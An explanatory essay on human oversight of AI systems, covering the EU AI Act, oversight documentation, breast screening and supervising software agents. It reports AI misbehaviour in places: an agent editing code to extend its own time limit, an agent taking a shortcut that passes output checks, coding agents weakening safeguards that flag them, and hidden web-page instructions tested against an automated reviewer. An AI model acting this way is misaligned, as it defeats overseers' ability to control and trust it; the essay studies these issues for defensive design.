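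The law requires that people are "enabled" to do these things, so it is unclear how well they must do them. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. They suggest combining checklists and tests, for example by running a test where a checklist leaves doubt. That seems right, and it would make sense to start by testing with planted errors, because a person can complete the training, have every permission and still accept whatever the screen shows.

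The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to give companies more time, partly because technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The 2024 Act lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would normally apply to mammography software.

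Most of the standards have not been published yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law, but there is no such standard for human oversight yet.

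### Oversight and control

Showing that oversight works is difficult partly because the word can mean either stopping a mistake or finding out about it later. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses separate terms for these. Control means technical and operational measures that prevent failures, either set up in advance or applied while the system runs. Examples are a dose limit in an infusion pump and a requirement that a nurse approve each dose. Oversight mostly means reviewing what has happened or governing the system from a distance. A monthly audit of doses, for example, can lead someone to correct errors or change the limit, but it can't stop the dose that the pump is giving now.

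The distinction is useful for reading Article 14. The article is titled "Human oversight", but its requirements that people be able to override outputs and stop the system are mostly requirements for control. If a hospital responded to them with only a monthly audit, nobody would be able to prevent harm.

Control and oversight are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated production line. She oversees the system if it is defined as the production line alone, but she is part of its control if the definition includes her. They also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and can trigger a control, so a supervisor's work can fall into both categories. It is safer for a designer to ask whether the person can act before the harm happens than to argue about which word applies.

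More importantly, they argue that the organisation has to show that its measures are sufficient for each specific risk. Saying that there is a human in the loop isn't enough, because the system may be too fast to supervise meaningfully, or nobody may understand it well enough to recognise a failure.

Where there is no better measure, one suggestion is to estimate the share of errors that oversight corrects by multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a nurse reviews 90% of the risky doses, notices 80% of the errors among them and corrects 90% of those in time. The nurse then corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the errors, and roughly a third get through. The detection rate is the hardest to obtain, because the hospital's records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Planting known errors is one way to measure it.

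### Writing down who monitors and who intervenes

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting human oversight of an AI system. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The first part describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second covers the purpose of the oversight, its tools, the people responsible and the rules they work under. The third sets out how those people monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

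The second and third parts can cover up to three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with one case at a time. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual fall in accuracy. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. One person can have a role in more than one layer, and a problem she can't solve in one layer should go to another.

The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the diagnosis of brain scans. In the hiring example, writing down the roles showed that two people shared responsibility in a way that could lead each to leave a problem to the other. This is useful to know, but the researchers filled in the examples themselves and haven't tested whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

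Here is a short version for breast screening under the Swedish rule, where the task is to decide which women need further tests. The software scores the scans and helps find suspicious areas, but it may do worse with a new scanner or with patients unlike those it was trained on. Radiologists in a public screening programme make the decisions under time pressure. The staffing and intervals in the table are illustrative and don't describe how the trial was run.

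| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors? | The radiologist reading the scan | A senior radiologist and a data analyst | A compliance officer and the regulator |
| What do they look at? | The images, the score and earlier mammograms | The share of scans scoring 10, recall rates, and interval cancers by score | Audits, incident reports and whether the use matches the approval |
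| How often? | Every scan | Monthly, and after each software or scanner update | Yearly, and after a serious incident |
| How do they intervene? | Recall the woman despite a low score, or ask for a second reader | Give more scans a second reader, or suspend the software | Order changes or withdraw approval |
| What could go wrong? | A low score makes her look less carefully | Missed cancers may take two years to appear | Auditors check documents, not whether radiologists catch errors |

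The completed table shows that when the software gives a scan a low score, the only person who can correct that decision in time is the single radiologist whom the score may have reassured. A second radiologist could check a random sample of low-scoring scans, but even a large sample would contain few cancers. Suppose screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, nine in ten scans score 9 or less, and 12.9% of the cancers are among them. A sample of 1,000 low-scoring scans would then contain fewer than one cancer on average, and the first radiologist would probably have found it already.

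The programme would learn more by adding old scans with known cancers and low software scores to the radiologists' normal work, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage X-rays. Fifty such scans would give a first estimate of how often a single reader misses a cancer that the software has also missed. The programme would have to remove these scans from the results before sending out letters.

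## Applying the choice to software agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. A user gives it a goal in ordinary words, and it plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write software. A programmer who supervises an agent and approves one harmless command after another may start to look less carefully, just as a radiologist may after seeing only normal scans all morning.

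### Planning together, approving steps or leaving it to run

Suppose a user wants an agent to speed up a slow web page. She could write the plan with it. The agent proposes showing visitors a stored copy of the page, she crosses that out because the prices change every minute, and the agent proposes shrinking the images instead. This is close to shared control, like the nurse and the program assigning hospital beds, because both shape the plan and can respond to each other's changes. Editing a file together is a little further from shared control. The agent writes a passage while she waits, then waits while she corrects it, so strictly speaking they are trading control in very short turns.

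She can also have the agent show her each command and wait for her approval before running it. This is supervision by consent, level 5 on the ten-level scale, and the work stops if she goes to lunch. Or she can supervise by exception, letting the agent run for an hour and hearing from it only when it finishes, gets stuck or attempts something that a rule forbids. The agent then keeps working while she is away, but it also carries out any action the rules don't cover.

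For software agents, two of the six questions largely determine when to share and when to supervise. An agent can rewrite a file in less than a second, too fast for a person to share the typing, so sharing makes sense only on the higher layers, where the programmer and the agent choose the goal and the approach. Many programmers also run several agents at once, and this fan-out limits how closely they can work with each one. The answers to the other four questions depend on the task. Most programming, unlike driving or surgical stitching, can stop at any moment without harm, but a command that deletes customer records may leave no time margin.

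### Where the older definitions fit badly

The MIT arm that took nuts off bolts could choose only between outcomes that its operator had listed in advance, whereas a software agent that meets an obstacle can write a new plan. In 2024, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh (2026) describe this case in *The Oversight Fallacy* and argue that people who give an agent a goal delegate discretion as well as action. A supervisor's approval of the original plan doesn't cover the new one, and the agent may be able to edit the file that contains the limit she set.

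Operating limits are also hard to apply to software agents. Designers can write down that a lane-keeping system needs readable markings, but an agent accepts almost any request, and its success may depend on details nobody thought to list, such as an outdated instruction in an old file. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) discuss a proposal to define the conditions in which a system may operate and require human intervention outside them. They object that complex surroundings contain too many unknowns and keep changing. An organisation can still restrict what an agent can access or change, which is much easier to specify than what the agent does well.

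Levels of automation are also hard to apply to software agents, because the agent often decides when to ask for consent. It may request consent for one command (level 5), then run the next and report it afterwards (level 7). A description of how control is divided should therefore list the actions that always need consent, even if the agent rates them as safe.

### What users approve and interrupt

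Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for people on roughly their tenth session.

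These two trends are compatible because people seem to move from supervision by consent to supervision by exception, approving less and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors, since nobody checked whether their interruptions were right. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before their 750th session.

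The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The study concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, partly by comparing these times with an estimate that a model could complete five-hour tasks. But the five hours is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent ran. The default settings at the time also required people to approve every action, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting they found annoying.

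When the agent asks for permission, users nearly always grant it, accepting 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans the agent showed them is more informative. A user sees a plan once, in language close to her own goal, but may see hundreds of command prompts a day. Some of the rejections were probably matters of taste, but the rate suggests that people have more to contribute before the work starts than during it.

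Many users had already turned off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the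 user's own systems.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

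Requiring both checks would have added very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to spot.

The design is better than most, because each person met only one surprise and the sample was large. But Anthropic sells the product that performed best. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where deleting a database would do them no harm. A programmer guarding her own company's data may check more carefully, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how she would do. The decline over a session is easier to believe, since it fits what Mackworth found in the 1940s with people watching a pointer.

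The experiment compared approval with automated review, but it had no group that planned with the agent or watched it run. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing those kinds of involvement. In that study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during execution, but people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. So joint planning requires both a readable plan and someone who knows enough about the task to see what the plan leaves out.

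Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such knowledge can help. A web agent completed 30.3% of a set of research tasks alone and 51.9% when it could work with a simulated user, another language model that had extra information about each task. Because the user was simulated, the test doesn't measure how long a person would stay attentive.

### How much work passes between checks

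The evaluation group METR estimates how large a task an agent can finish without help. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025.

A person who checks only after 27 hours' worth of work should expect to find a failure half the time. For a rough idea of how often to check instead, assume that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025. The chance that it completes t hours of work is then

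0.5^(t/27)

| Chance of success wanted | Work between checks, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because measured horizons at higher success rates have tended to be shorter than this model predicts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. The rate of growth is more reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

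Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. Agents did worse on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention.

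| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Agents that needed help also didn't necessarily do any damage.

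The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. If that ratio applied to the table above, 8.7 hours would shrink to about 16 minutes. The ratio is very rough because it depends on converting scores from one benchmark into another, but an organisation that sets its checks from METR's figure alone will probably check its own work too rarely. It would do better to record how often its own agents need help with each type of task.

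If METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the amount of work an agent can do between checks at a given success rate will grow about tenfold in a year. People won't read ten times faster, so the checks will have to cover a smaller share of the work or rely more on software.

### Supervising a tool or working in a team

Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is the wrong model for such systems. They review military experience, including that of Patriot missile crews, and find the familiar problems of lost awareness and too much trust. They also find that changes in the surroundings upset a fixed division of tasks, and that organisations focus on how well the system performs and neglect legal and ethical risks.

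These problems can make each other worse. A supervisor who rarely acts loses skill and intervenes badly, and the organisation responds by automating more. Anthropic's switch to auto mode after finding that people approve almost everything fits this pattern. The cycle does the most harm if the organisation still relies on the supervisor to catch what the new automation misses.

Tsamados and colleagues prefer human-machine teaming, in which control comes from people and AI systems working together. Their main reason is that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, don't fit the traditional idea of a supervisor who sets a goal and then watches. People instruct these models in conversation, often many times during a task. Developers also keep changing the models while they are in use, so what a supervisor has learned about where an agent tends to fail may be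 out of date within a month.

That describes planning with an agent well, and the rejected plans suggest that people have something to add there. It is less convincing as a description of the hours that follow. Seeing fifty harmless commands tires a teammate as much as a supervisor, and an agent with a conversational manner may still not mention the assumption that matters. Teaming is therefore a reason to move human effort towards the plan, but it doesn't replace checks on what the agent does afterwards.

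### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh's report, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. The answer was within the permitted error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

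Another risk in the same laboratory came from using two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In their view, companies mostly provide the control, through pause buttons and approval prompts. A pause button (which Article 14 also requires for high-risk systems) doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

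More detailed records don't solve this, because somebody has to read them. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading for a one-line answer. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. A better approach is to show a few signs that matter for the task. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

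The fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice but does not measure how common they are. It comes from a laboratory that was looking for these errors, and an ordinary user would probably have accepted the fly result.

### Automated review and reversible actions

One reply to this criticism is that people don't have to do all the checking. Anthropic's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit code within a project without review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. A reviewing model checks only actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

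In a test on 10,000 real actions, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions attempted by agents, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

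Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

Attackers are a separate problem because they can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An outside company ran 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one attack provide less evidence than ten different attacks, and 72 independent attacks would rule out only rates above about 4%.

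The reply is partly right. Software is much better than a tired person at recognising a dangerous command, and a backup can reduce some disasters to an inconvenience. But a backup can't unsend an email, and an automated reviewer that judges one command at a time would not detect that a single fly had been used in place of the group. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the reviewer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

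### Moving a hospital's appointments

Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, the live one that people depend on. A migration changes a database's structure or moves its contents elsewhere. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to move 1.2 million appointment records, 40,000 of them for future visits, to a new database overnight.

The worst errors may be those that show no obvious sign. If the old database stores local time and the new one stores universal time, an agent that applies the summer time difference all year will shift every winter appointment by an hour, yet all the records will arrive and the totals will match. Rarer errors are even harder to find by checking records. If 40 of the 40,000 future appointments are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

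The hospital could divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Arrangement | Last word | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the same appointment in both databases | Shared: a booking clerk, an engineer and the agent write the rules together | Booking manager | Work doesn't start |
| How to convert each field | Shared: the engineer and the agent edit one plan | Engineer | Work doesn't start |
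| How to write and repair the migration program | Supervision by exception, on a separate copy | Engineer, who can reject the program | The agent carries on |
| Whether the trial run worked | A separate program compares every record, and the clerk examines the differences | Booking manager | The live run doesn't start |
| When to freeze bookings and begin | A person alone | Operations manager | Bookings continue as usual |
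| Which command to run next during the live copy | Supervision by exception, with automated review | Engineer on duty, who can stop it | The agent carries on until a stop rule applies |
| Whether clinics switch to the new database | Supervision by consent | Operations manager | Clinics keep the old one |
| When to delete the old database | Two people, a month later, with no access for the agent | Operations manager | The old one stays |

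The clerk is there because she knows things the databases don't record. The eye clinic, for instance, books patients twice on purpose, once for eye drops and once for the doctor. An agent looking for duplicates might delete the second booking, and an engineer might approve the deletion.

The engineer approves the plan for the live copy instead of each command. In batches of 10,000, the copy takes 120 commands, and asking her to approve 120 similar commands after midnight would recreate the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst. The plan names the databases, the tables and the permitted operations, which makes the automated reviewer less likely to misread what she agreed to. During the trial, the agent has no password for the live database, so a mistaken command can't reach it. For the live run, the agent gets permission only to read the old database and write to the new one.

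Someone other than the agent should write the comparison program, because a program with the same mistake about winter time would not detect the error. The clerk can also compare a few printed clinic lists from before and after the clocks change.

The run stops, without anyone's permission, if:

- the comparison finds a missing, duplicated or altered appointment that the written rules don't explain;
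- the agent tries to delete anything, use another password, or change the logs, the backups or the reviewer's settings;
- the reviewer blocks three commands in a row;
- the agent proposes any change to the approved plan;
- the comparison program sends no signal for 60 seconds;
- the engineer, the clerk or the booking manager asks for a stop.

Stopping is safe at this stage because the old database is still complete. The agent keeps the copied data for inspection but can't resume until the engineer approves.

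A deadline can also force a stop. Bookings freeze at 22:00, and the reception desks open at 07:00. Staff write down urgent bookings on paper overnight and need 90 minutes to type them into whichever database the hospital will use, so the operations manager has to decide by 05:30. Aiming for 05:00 leaves half an hour to spare. The full comparison takes 40 minutes and people need an hour to examine the results, so copying has to end by 03:20. To finish by then, the agent must average at least 62.5 records a second, which is 450,000 records by midnight. If it has copied fewer, the engineer should call off the move unless she can explain the delay and expects the agent to catch up.

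Going back is harder after the switch because new bookings would exist only in the new database. For the first month, the new system should therefore copy each booking to the old database. If a clinic finds patients arriving at the wrong time, the operations manager can then return to the old database without losing the bookings made since the switch. Before she does, someone should check that the copied bookings are correct, because an error in the time conversion could by then be in both databases.
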